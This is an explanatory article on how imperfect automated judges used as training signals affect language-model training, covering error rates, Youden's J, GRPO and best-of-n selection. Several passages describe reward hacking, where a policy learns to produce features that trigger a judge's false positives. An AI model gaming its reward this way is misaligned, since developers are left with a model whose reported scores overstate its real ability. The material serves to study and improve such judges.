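# Imperfect automated judges as training signals, and how to measure gains over the untuned base model

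## What are an automated judge and an untuned base model?

An automated judge is software that scores a language model's answers without a person reading them. It may be a short program that compares a number with an answer key, or a second language model instructed to grade. Developers use its scores to pick one of several answers or to train the model to answer better. The untuned base model is the model before that training, and any claim that a judge improved a model is a comparison with it. All judges in practical use make mistakes, so it is not obvious why training on their scores works at all, and it is even harder to tell whether it has worked.

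In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compared pairs of answers against written principles and its preferences supplied a training signal. Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a model on the result of a programmatic check. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), traces the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a training recipe from 2024, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with later popularising the approach through its model R1.

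### Eight answers to one problem

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that researchers often use to test models. In one problem, seven islands each have a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer is 448/15625, or 0.028672.

Suppose a model writes eight answers. Two end in 448/15625, one ends in the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, and five are wrong. The judge is an answer checker that accepts only the fraction, so it gives the first two answers a score of 1 and the other six, including the correct decimal, a score of 0. The eight answers are invented, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a rule checker rejected this same decimal. The paper's second judge, a language model, also rejected it.

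The simplest use of the eight scores is best-of-n, which returns one of the accepted answers and leaves the model unchanged. To change the model, a developer can fine-tune it on the accepted answers, which means training it further to imitate them. The developer can also build preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and train the model to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, an update shifts the policy towards the high-scoring answers, and the updated policy writes the next batch. After the first update, the judge is therefore scoring answers from a model that its own scores have changed.

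The usual algorithm for that loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It takes a group of G answers to the same prompt, with scores r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Training makes every token (word or word fragment) of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Many recipes, including the one that Cai and colleagues used, also add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting model.

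In the treasure example, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. One of those six is the right answer in decimal form, so the update pushes its probability down with the same weight as it does for the five wrong answers. With a perfect judge, all three right answers would have had an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77.

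### Kinds of judge

Judges differ most in what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it (strips spaces, converts formats) and tests whether it equals a reference. For code, the judge is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and compare its output with the expected output.

A reward model is a neural network trained to give an answer a numerical score for quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique, used reward models trained on people's choices between answers. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer.

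A language model can also be the judge. If it has a reference answer, it decides whether the answer being judged means the same thing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) divides such judges into models specially trained for this comparison and general-purpose models that are only prompted, and tests 13 of them against a rule checker on 168 cases. Its training runs suggest that the choice of judge matters most where answers are hard to verify, and much less on competition problems with plain numbers as answers. Judges can also be generative, writing out reasoning and then a verdict, or discriminative, giving the verdict directly. Without a reference answer, the model has to work out for itself whether the answer is right, which is harder. A rubric judge is an intermediate case that scores the answer on each criterion in a list, such as "mentions the drug interaction". Developers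 use it for medical advice or open-ended writing, where no single answer is correct.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

To count mistakes, researchers need a gold label for each answer: a verdict that they treat as true, from a checked answer key, executed tests or an expert. Take 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right, and an invented judge:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
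| Right answers | 360 true positives | 40 false negatives | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 60 false positives | 540 true negatives | 600 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, 360 of 400, or 90%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects, the remaining 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 60 of 600, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 360 of 420, or about 86%.

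Precision depends on the model as well as the judge. If the same judge grades 1,000 answers from a weaker model, of which only 100 are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Its TPR and FPR are unchanged, but its precision falls to 50%. For this reason, theoretical work on noisy rewards uses the two rates, and especially TPR minus FPR, known as Youden's J.

Some judges give a graded score, say from 0 to 1, so each acceptance threshold produces its own two-by-two table. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Gupta and Joshi report that a method using the policy's own probability of the reference answer as the reward reached an AUC of about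 0.90 against human labels on general-knowledge data, compared with 0.61 for a rule checker and 0.69 for a language-model verifier.

### How often real judges err

Cai and colleagues counted grading errors on 500 answers that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to MATH-500 problems. The rule checker made 52 false negatives (10.4%) and no false positives. A language-model verifier made 81 false negatives (16.2%) and 168 false positives (33.6%). In one false positive, the verifier gave full marks to an attempt at the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, although the model had miscopied the series and then printed a long run of empty answer boxes.

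These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, not error rates as defined in the table above, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi repeats them without the denominator. The error rates must be higher. The verifier rejected 81 right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and 168 false positives among 419 is an FPR of at least 40%. By the same reasoning, its FNR was at least 24%. The paper does not give the number of right answers, but whatever it was, the verifier's TPR was at most four percentage points above its FPR, so its acceptance carried almost no information about correctness on this set. This result covers only one small judge and one model prone to malformed output, and better judges exist.

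Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule checkers on answers from a stronger model. They used the language model GPT-4o to supply the gold labels, after checking it against people on 1,000 examples. The rule checkers had a precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%, with recall down to 78% on the hardest of four datasets. Recall also fell as the model that wrote the answers became more capable, which is a problem because the training is meant to produce a more capable model.

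The same team then gave language-model judges only the answers that a rule checker had rejected. On these answers, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters had 79% precision and 59% recall, while the best specially trained verifier had 90% precision and 86% recall. These figures aren't comparable with those of the rule checkers, because the rules had already accepted the easy correct answers. Applying the rule checker first and the language model only to its rejections raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

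Other kinds of judge err in other directions, according to the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect. Unit tests tend to accept too many wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker making repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed. One reward model for mathematics was strict, with an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%, though the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions. A language-model judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A weak rubric judge on medical criteria had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, with the verdicts of a panel of stronger models taken as correct.

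Error rates throughout this literature are easy to misread if the reader overlooks the denominator. An audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected found that 38.5% were right. This figure is the number of false negatives divided by all rejected answers, so it is neither the false negative rate (FNR) nor a share of all answers. It would be high even for a good checker if the model were nearly always right.

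### Where the errors come from

Some errors are present before the judge runs, because the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels, and 16.4% turned out to be correct. Sometimes no reference could settle whether an answer is correct. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π depends on the question and on how strictly the examiner marks.

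A rule checker's verdict also depends on how it extracts answers and handles formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four common checker setups. The setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two setups were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In the library's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop added to an answer that had passed without it. These percentages are not error rates in training, because the rewrites were constructed and real models do not produce them in equal proportions. They do show that describing a judge only as a "rule checker" leaves out details that can change many of its verdicts.

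The comparison can also be faulty. One of Xin's four setups treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

Errors like these are systematic, meaning they recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as a full stop or a large number. Random errors affect right answers (or wrong ones) regardless of their other features. Training can teach a policy to produce the features that trigger systematic errors, but it can't teach the policy which answers will benefit from random ones. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the judge's score through the judge's errors instead of through better answers.

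### The untuned base model and its score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a given prompt should yield the same answer each time. Sampling at temperature 1 draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the probable tokens more strongly. The treasure example needs sampling because greedy decoding would produce the same answer all eight times.

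With sampling, a model has no single score on a problem. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. If n samples contain c correct ones, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. Three right answers out of eight give a pass@1 of 37.5% and a pass@4 of 93%. The two measures can lie far apart in practice too. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, Cai and colleagues report 34.2% pass@1 and 79.3% pass@8 for the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any reinforcement learning. An evaluator that produces such scores for a finished model, and takes no part in training it, is a grader. It can err in all the ways that a judge can.

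"Base model" has two meanings in these papers. Many researchers use it for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Huang and colleagues use the term this way for Qwen2.5-7B Base. In the tables of Cai and colleagues, "Base" means whatever model the run started from, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its makers had already tuned to follow instructions. The second meaning is the useful one for measuring what a judge contributed, so the untuned base model here is the exact checkpoint (the saved state of the model) from which the tuning run started, even if it had been tuned before.

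The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting checkpoint. Cai and colleagues trained two models of the same size with the same rule checker as judge. Average pass@1 over six benchmarks rose from 20.3% to 31.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 45.2% to 50.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model.

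## Why can a judge that makes mistakes still improve a model?

Both of those models improved even though their judge, a rule checker, rejects some right answers. To be useful, a judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The reason is easiest to see when the judge only filters answers, with no training involved.

### Filtering answers

Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Accepted right answers then make up a·TPR of all the answers, and accepted wrong answers make up (1 − a)·FPR. The precision is therefore

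$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\cdot\text{TPR}}{a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

If a model with an accuracy of 40% produces 1,000 answers, 400 are right and 600 are wrong. A judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% accepts 320 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones. Of the 500 accepted answers, 64% are right. The judge made 260 mistakes, but the accuracy of the answers it accepted is still 24 percentage points higher than that of the full set.

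Subtracting a from the precision shows when this works:

$$\text{precision} - a = \frac{a(1-a)\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})}{a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts. If the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every term except TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J, is positive. The accepted answers are therefore more accurate on average than the original set exactly when J is above zero. At J = 0 they are equally accurate, and below zero they are less accurate, so the developer should keep the rejected answers instead.

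The sign of J determines whether filtering helps, but the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. Filtering multiplies the model's starting odds (right answers per wrong answer) by TPR/FPR. In the example, 2/3 times 8/3 gives 16/9, which is 64% correct, as before. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) split the scores of three existing reward models into accept and reject, and estimated both rates for each model. The last two columns below apply the formula to a model with 40% accuracy.

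| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Share accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 80.0% | 30.0% | 0.50 | 50% | 64% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 26% | 95% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 67.6% | 21.6% | 0.46 | 40% | 68% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 76.7% | 53.0% | 0.24 | 62% | 49% |

The Llama-based reward model has a lower J than the invented judge, but a larger share of the answers it accepts are correct. Even the code reward model, which accepts more than half of the wrong programs, would lift the model from 40% to 49%. The wrong answers in these tests were artificial corruptions, and a reward model may accept a model's own mistakes more or less often.

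### Why a judge's accuracy misleads

A judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is a poor basis for choosing a judge. It equals a·TPR + (1 − a)·(1 − FPR), so it depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and the judge has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 10%. Only 36% of the judge's verdicts are correct, because it rejects most of the right answers, yet 96% of the answers it accepts are right. A judge that accepts everything has 90% accuracy on the same answers, but it is useless because its TPR and FPR are both 100%, which makes J zero. The strict judge's drawback is that it accepts only 28% of the answers.

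*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this kind between two judges that detect safety violations. Among 1,000 labelled items, 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of them and passed 85% of the harmless items, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, and guessing scores 50%.

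Their recommendation is meant for judges that compare how often different models misbehave, and it only partly applies to filtering. Of the items that the second judge flagged, 41% were violations, against 32% for the first, so a developer who wanted a clean collection of violations would be better off with the second judge, despite its lower J.

### From filtering to training

If a developer fine-tuned the model on the answers the judge accepted, and the model learned to imitate them perfectly, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 64%. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers, and the judge's errors affect training through the average reward.

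Write truth = 1 for a right answer and truth = 0 for a wrong one. The judge gives a right answer a reward of 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong answer a reward of 1 with probability FPR. One line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid\text{truth}] = \text{FPR} + J\cdot\text{truth}$$

With truth = 0 this gives FPR, and with truth = 1 it gives FPR + (TPR − FPR), which is TPR. Cai and colleagues prove the same relation, assuming that the error rates do not vary with the question or the answer and that an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

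GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In a large group that average is FPR + J·a, so the difference averages J·(truth − a). FPR cancels because, if the judge wrongly rewards all wrong answers at the same rate, it adds the same amount to the group average as to each answer's expected reward. In the running example the average reward is 0.50. A right answer earns 0.80 on average, which is 0.30 above the group average, and a wrong answer earns 0.30, which is 0.20 below it. A perfect judge would have given +0.60 and −0.40. Because the imperfect judge has a J of 0.50, it halves both values but keeps their signs.

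On this account, J is the fraction of the training signal that the judge preserves. The rule checkers that Huang and colleagues tested would preserve a little under 86% of it on average, and the language-model verifier in the study by Cai and colleagues would preserve at most 4%.

Individual updates still vary around the average. A group can easily contain a rewarded wrong answer and a rejected right one, which makes its update point the wrong way. These errors cancel only over many groups. With J = 0.50, the useful part of the update is half as large as with a perfect judge, but the random part is about the same size, so the developer needs roughly four times as many answers to get an equally reliable direction. Raising the learning rate does not help because it magnifies both parts.

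### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues work out the effect in a theorem. Without the division, as in a variant of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO, the judge's errors shrink the expected gradient by exactly J. With the division, they shrink it by

$$J\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation that a perfect judge's rewards would have and σ̃ is that of the actual rewards. For a judge that accepts a share q of the answers, σ̃ is √(q(1 − q)). In the running example σ is 0.49 and σ̃ is 0.50, so the division changes almost nothing.

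When right answers are rare, GRPO takes larger steps with a judge that is too strict than with one that is too lenient, even if the two have the same J (true positive rate minus false positive rate). This is because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A false negative turns one of the few 1s into a 0, which narrows the spread, while a false positive gives a 1 to one of the many wrong answers, which widens it. When most answers are right, GRPO takes larger steps with the lenient judge.

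### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow these average updates through a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, so that p = 1 − a. In their simplest version, p changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards, called σ̃ above. The fraction J/σ(p) is the gap between the average advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one. The product p(1 − p) appears twice for different reasons. An update comes from the contrast between right and wrong answers, so the policy has to produce both. And a push on the policy's internal scores changes a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

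When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything in the equation except J is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. When J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and in a real run it only drifts with sampling noise. When J is negative, the share rises until nearly all the model's answers are wrong.

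Progress is fastest on problems of medium difficulty. With a perfect judge, the equation gives a rate about 12 times higher at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.95. Rad and colleagues also solve a fuller version that groups answers by recurring routes of reasoning, not just by whether they are right or wrong. In this version, the sign of J still determines whether the model improves or gets worse, and the correct route that was most probable at the start eventually replaces the other correct routes.

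From this they conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. With J = 0.5, a noisy run needs roughly twice as many steps as a clean one. Even by their own mathematics, this understates the slowdown late in training. Under a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, but if the judge has any false negatives, it falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then requires ten times the total training time, compared with about three times under a perfect judge. A developer who stops training at a fixed date would therefore end up with a less accurate model if the judge has false negatives.

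### The test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with GRPO to write Python programs. They had 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, and sampled eight answers per prompt. Unit tests supplied a gold label for each answer, and the researchers then flipped each label independently at random, with chosen probabilities. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each setting five times. The untuned base model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

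| J | FPR | FNR | Pass@1 after training | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |

The boundary falls at J = 0, as the equation predicts. Runs with a noisy judge recovered 73% of the clean run's 8.0-point gain at J = 0.7, and 40% and 23% in the two runs at J = 0.3. These shares are close to J, as one would expect if the runs were still in an early stage in which J determines how fast the model improves.

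The equation is less accurate when J is negative. At J = −0.1, it predicts that the model will get worse at most about a tenth as fast as the clean run improves, but the real model lost almost all of its ability within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model may write longer answers as it deteriorates, some of which exceed the length limit. The training software gives those answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

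The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the result, even when errors are random. One judge never accepted a wrong program but rejected 70% of the right ones, and the model reached 16.0%. The other accepted every right program along with 70% of the wrong ones, and the model reached 14.6%. False positives therefore did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this result with their late-stage formulas, but the formulas imply the opposite, since they predict a faster decline for a judge without false negatives, and that judge did worse.

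The standard deviation gives a better explanation. On a prompt where 12.8% of the answers are right, and with very large groups, the advantage gap J/σ(p) is 1.56 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one. In groups of eight, the strict judge rejects all the answers 73% of the time, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Its lead shrinks to about 25%, but it still comes out ahead, as it did in the experiment. The measured difference is small, about eight problems out of 594, and the explanation holds only while most answers are wrong, so the result does not show that false positives are generally more harmful than false negatives.

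The experiment can't settle whether a judge's errors affect the model's final accuracy. Accuracy rose throughout training in all the runs with J above zero, and 1,410 steps were too few to show where the curves level off. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final accuracy and claim only that the curves are consistent with a common endpoint, but the curves are also consistent with different endpoints. The runs support the narrower claim that a judge with random errors and a positive J improved the model, and that a worse judge improved it less in the same number of steps.

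### Independent and fixed errors

In that experiment, the errors were random because a computer flipped a weighted coin for every answer. The result depends heavily on that randomness, as a second round of filtering shows. In this round, the same judge grades the 500 answers that survived the first filter, 320 right and 180 wrong.

If the judge's errors are independent from one round to the next, it accepts 80% of the 320 right answers and 30% of the 180 wrong ones. That leaves 256 right and 54 wrong, so about 83% are right. A third round would raise the share to about 93%. If the errors are instead fixed to particular answers, so that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, it accepts all 500 again, and the share of right answers stays at 64% however often the developer repeats the filter.

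The judge's J was 0.50 on the original 1,000 answers, whether its errors were independent or fixed. On the 500 survivors, J is still 0.50 if the errors are independent. If the errors are fixed, the judge accepts all 500, right and wrong, so J is zero. J therefore depends on both the judge and the set of answers, and training changes the answers. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to vary over time, but they kept it constant in their experiments.

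Most real checkers are of the fixed kind. A rule checker is a deterministic program, so running it twice on one answer adds no information. Because the policy writes new answers in every round, the checker's errors can still behave like independent ones during training if they fall on features that the new answers share only by chance. But the errors repeat if the policy keeps writing the kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts. False negatives can also recur. In the treasure problem, more samples would only reinforce the push away from decimals.

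Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail when errors depend on content, and in that case they treat the two error rates as averages. These averages can hide patterns of error that affect training. In controlled experiments with hand-made error patterns, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that neither J nor the overall error rate predicted training outcomes well. The most damaging errors are those the policy can exploit by learning to produce whatever triggers a false positive.

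How far are real errors from independent? Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for an answer in 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model wrote to mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering and 1 would mean that all eight verdicts err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent observations:

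$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

For the judge's errors, eight answers therefore provide roughly as much information as fewer than two independent answers. The clustering was close to zero for answers with units of measurement and reached 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin argues that a majority vote among more judges would not remove the clustering, because it arises among the answers in the group.

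The figure needs some caution because Xin computed it from the rule checkers' verdicts, not from the human labels that the study collected for a smaller sample. Xin also warns that prompts differ in difficulty, which can produce a correlation across the whole collection even if errors are independent among answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi read the result in the same way and do not think it refutes the independence assumption. Clustering also does not always do harm. If the judge wrongly rejects all eight answers in a group, the scores are equal, so the policy loses a chance to learn but is not pushed in the wrong direction.

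### Prompts that the model never solves

Filtering and reinforcement learning can only favour some of the answers that the model already produces, so both formulas show no improvement at a = 0. If none of the answers are right, the precision of the accepted answers is zero however good the judge is, and p stays at 1 in the equation of Rad and colleagues.

Prompts that the model almost never solves are nearly as bad. If 1% of its answers to a prompt are right, only 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. A perfect judge would score all the answers in each of the other groups equally, so those 92% would produce no update. A judge with an FPR of 30% accepts two or three of the eight wrong answers in such a group on average, and the update makes them more probable. If the judge's errors are independent, these updates cancel in the long run and add only noise. If it accepts the same wrong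 answer every time, the updates steadily reinforce that answer, and the group contains no right answer to reward instead.

Groups with no signal are common in practice. In Xin's sample, 65% to 67% of the groups had eight equal scores, depending on the checker setup. If all prompts had been equally hard, the share would have been about 10%. Differences in difficulty alone could explain the gap, if easy prompts produced only accepted answers and hard prompts only rejected ones.

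Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen a model's existing routes of reasoning but can't reliably add new ones. But their equation treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so practice on problems it can sometimes solve may raise its success rate on a harder problem above zero, and the judge can then reward correct answers to that problem too.

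### What a KL penalty or a limited budget changes

The claim that noise leaves the outcome unchanged also holds only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A judge with a lower J gives a weaker reward signal, so training settles closer to the base model.

For clean rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO settles at a success rate above that of the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues extend the analysis to random errors. At the balance point, the odds of a right answer are

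$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_{\text{base}}}{1-a_{\text{base}}}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty (a tiny stabilising constant is left out). As long as J is positive, the exponential is greater than 1 and the tuned model beats the base model. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the noisy balance point lies strictly below the clean one. With the running example's 40% base accuracy and an artificially strong penalty of β = 2, training with a perfect judge settles at 66%, and training with the judge whose J is 0.50 settles at 52%. More steps would not close that gap.

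The analysis by Rad and colleagues agrees once they add a penalty. The share of wrong answers then settles at a single stable value, which is below the base model's if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero and above it if J is negative. When J is negative, the penalty prevents a total collapse but doesn't stop the model from getting worse. Gupta and Joshi use this result to reconcile the theory, which predicts that random errors leave the endpoint unchanged, with experiments in which such errors considerably lowered final accuracy. The prediction assumes no penalty and no limit on training passes, whereas the experiments had both.

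A limited training budget has a similar effect on the final score because the noisy run ends while still improving. If the errors are random, further training can recover at least part of the loss. Under a KL penalty, the developer would instead have to weaken the penalty or find a judge with a higher J.

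## What can the judge do for the untuned model without training?

A developer can use a judge without training by sampling n responses from the untuned base model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This method, called best-of-n, shows how much of a tuned model's gain selection alone could have provided.

### A yes/no judge

With a judge that only accepts or rejects, best-of-n returns one of the accepted answers at random, or any of the n sampled answers if the judge rejects them all. In the running example (40% accuracy, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%), the judge accepts half of the answers. Of these 64% are right, and of the rejected ones 16%. With four samples, the judge rejects all of them one time in sixteen, so the accuracy is

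$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 64\% + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 16\% = 61\%$$

Accuracy is 52% with two samples and just under 64% with eight, where it levels off. More samples make it more likely that the judge accepts at least one answer, but the returned answer is still a random pick from the accepted ones. Only 64% of those are right, so the judge's precision is the ceiling. At least one of four samples is right 87% of the time, and at least one of eight is right 98% of the time, but this judge can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones it also accepts.

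Only false positives create the ceiling. If a judge's FPR is zero, accuracy can reach 100% given enough samples, even if the judge rejects most of the right answers. The table compares three hypothetical judges, each with a J of 0.50, selecting among answers from the model whose accuracy is 40%.

| TPR | FPR | 2 samples | 4 samples | 16 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 52% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
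| 80% | 30% | 52% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 0% | 52% | 69% | 98% | 100% |

With two samples, the gain over a single answer is a(1 − a)·J, where a is the model's single-answer accuracy and J is TPR − FPR. The judges have the same J, so they give the same gain. With sixteen samples, their gains differ by 41 points because the ceiling depends on the ratio TPR/FPR.

Asking the judge several times about each answer can raise the ceiling only if the judge's mistakes vary from one call to the next. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models choose among 128 of their own answers while increasing the compute spent on judging. The random part of the ranking error shrank, while the systematic part levelled off. By the paper's extrapolation, the systematic part makes up 91% to 99% of the error as compute grows, across two models and three datasets.

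### Easy and hard problems

The ceiling also depends on how often the model is right, which varies from problem to problem. With the same judge, the ceiling is about 12% on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 96% on one it solves 90% of the time. The judge adds 7 points on the hard problem and 6 on the easy one, compared with 24 on a problem the model solves 40% of the time.

A benchmark average hides this. Suppose 59 of 100 problems are of the hard kind and 41 are of the easy kind. The model's average accuracy is again 40%, but the ceiling for best-of-n is 47%, not 64%. If the developer pooled all the answers and kept the accepted ones, 64% of those would still be right, because most of the right answers among them come from easy problems. Best-of-n has to return one answer for every problem, so 59% of its answers are to hard problems. A judge's precision on pooled answers can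 therefore badly overstate the accuracy of best-of-n with that judge.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, and they usually aren't. Judges without reference answers reject more right answers on hard problems, which lowers the ceiling there even further. Using a stronger model to write the answers doesn't necessarily help either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, as that model became stronger, the share of wrong answers that such a judge caught fell from 68% to 17%, so the FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The ratio TPR/FPR then can't exceed about 1.2, even if the judge accepts every right answer.

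### Graded scores

For a judge that gives graded scores, the curve of TPR against FPR, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, takes the place of the two single rates. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question this curve and the model's accuracy a completely determine the accuracy of best-of-n. If T(F) is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR equals F, the formula is

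$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 1-(1-a)\,n\int_0^1 \big[\,1-a\,T(F)-(1-a)F\,\big]^{n-1}\,dF$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong answer wins. Any of the n answers could win, and each is wrong with probability 1 − a. For a wrong answer to win, all n − 1 others must score below it, and the square bracket is the chance that a given one does. The integral averages over the scores a wrong answer can get.

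For n = 2, the formula reduces to a gain of a(1 − a)(2·AUC − 1). The area under the whole curve matters because two random answers can fall anywhere on the scale. As n grows, the winner's score tends to rise, until only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that almost no answers pass. The slope there replaces TPR/FPR, and the odds that the winner is right approach the model's starting odds times the slope. For the model with 40% accuracy, a slope of 10 gives a ceiling of 87%, and a slope of 1 gives 40%, which is no gain. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

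The slope can even be below 1 if the judge gives its very highest scores mostly to a certain kind of wrong answer. Accuracy can then rise over the first few samples and fall later. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall this way only if the curve isn't concave, meaning that somewhere a looser threshold lets in right answers at a better rate than a stricter one did.

Tests with few samples are weak evidence of how accurate selection will be with many. Best-of-4 mostly depends on roughly the top quarter of the judge's scores, and best-of-100 on the top hundredth. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any judge with a ceiling below 100% and any given n, there are other judges with practically the same results up to that n whose accuracy goes to 0% or to 100% as n grows further. Assuming that the accuracy curve is concave rules out the decline but still gives no useful upper limit.

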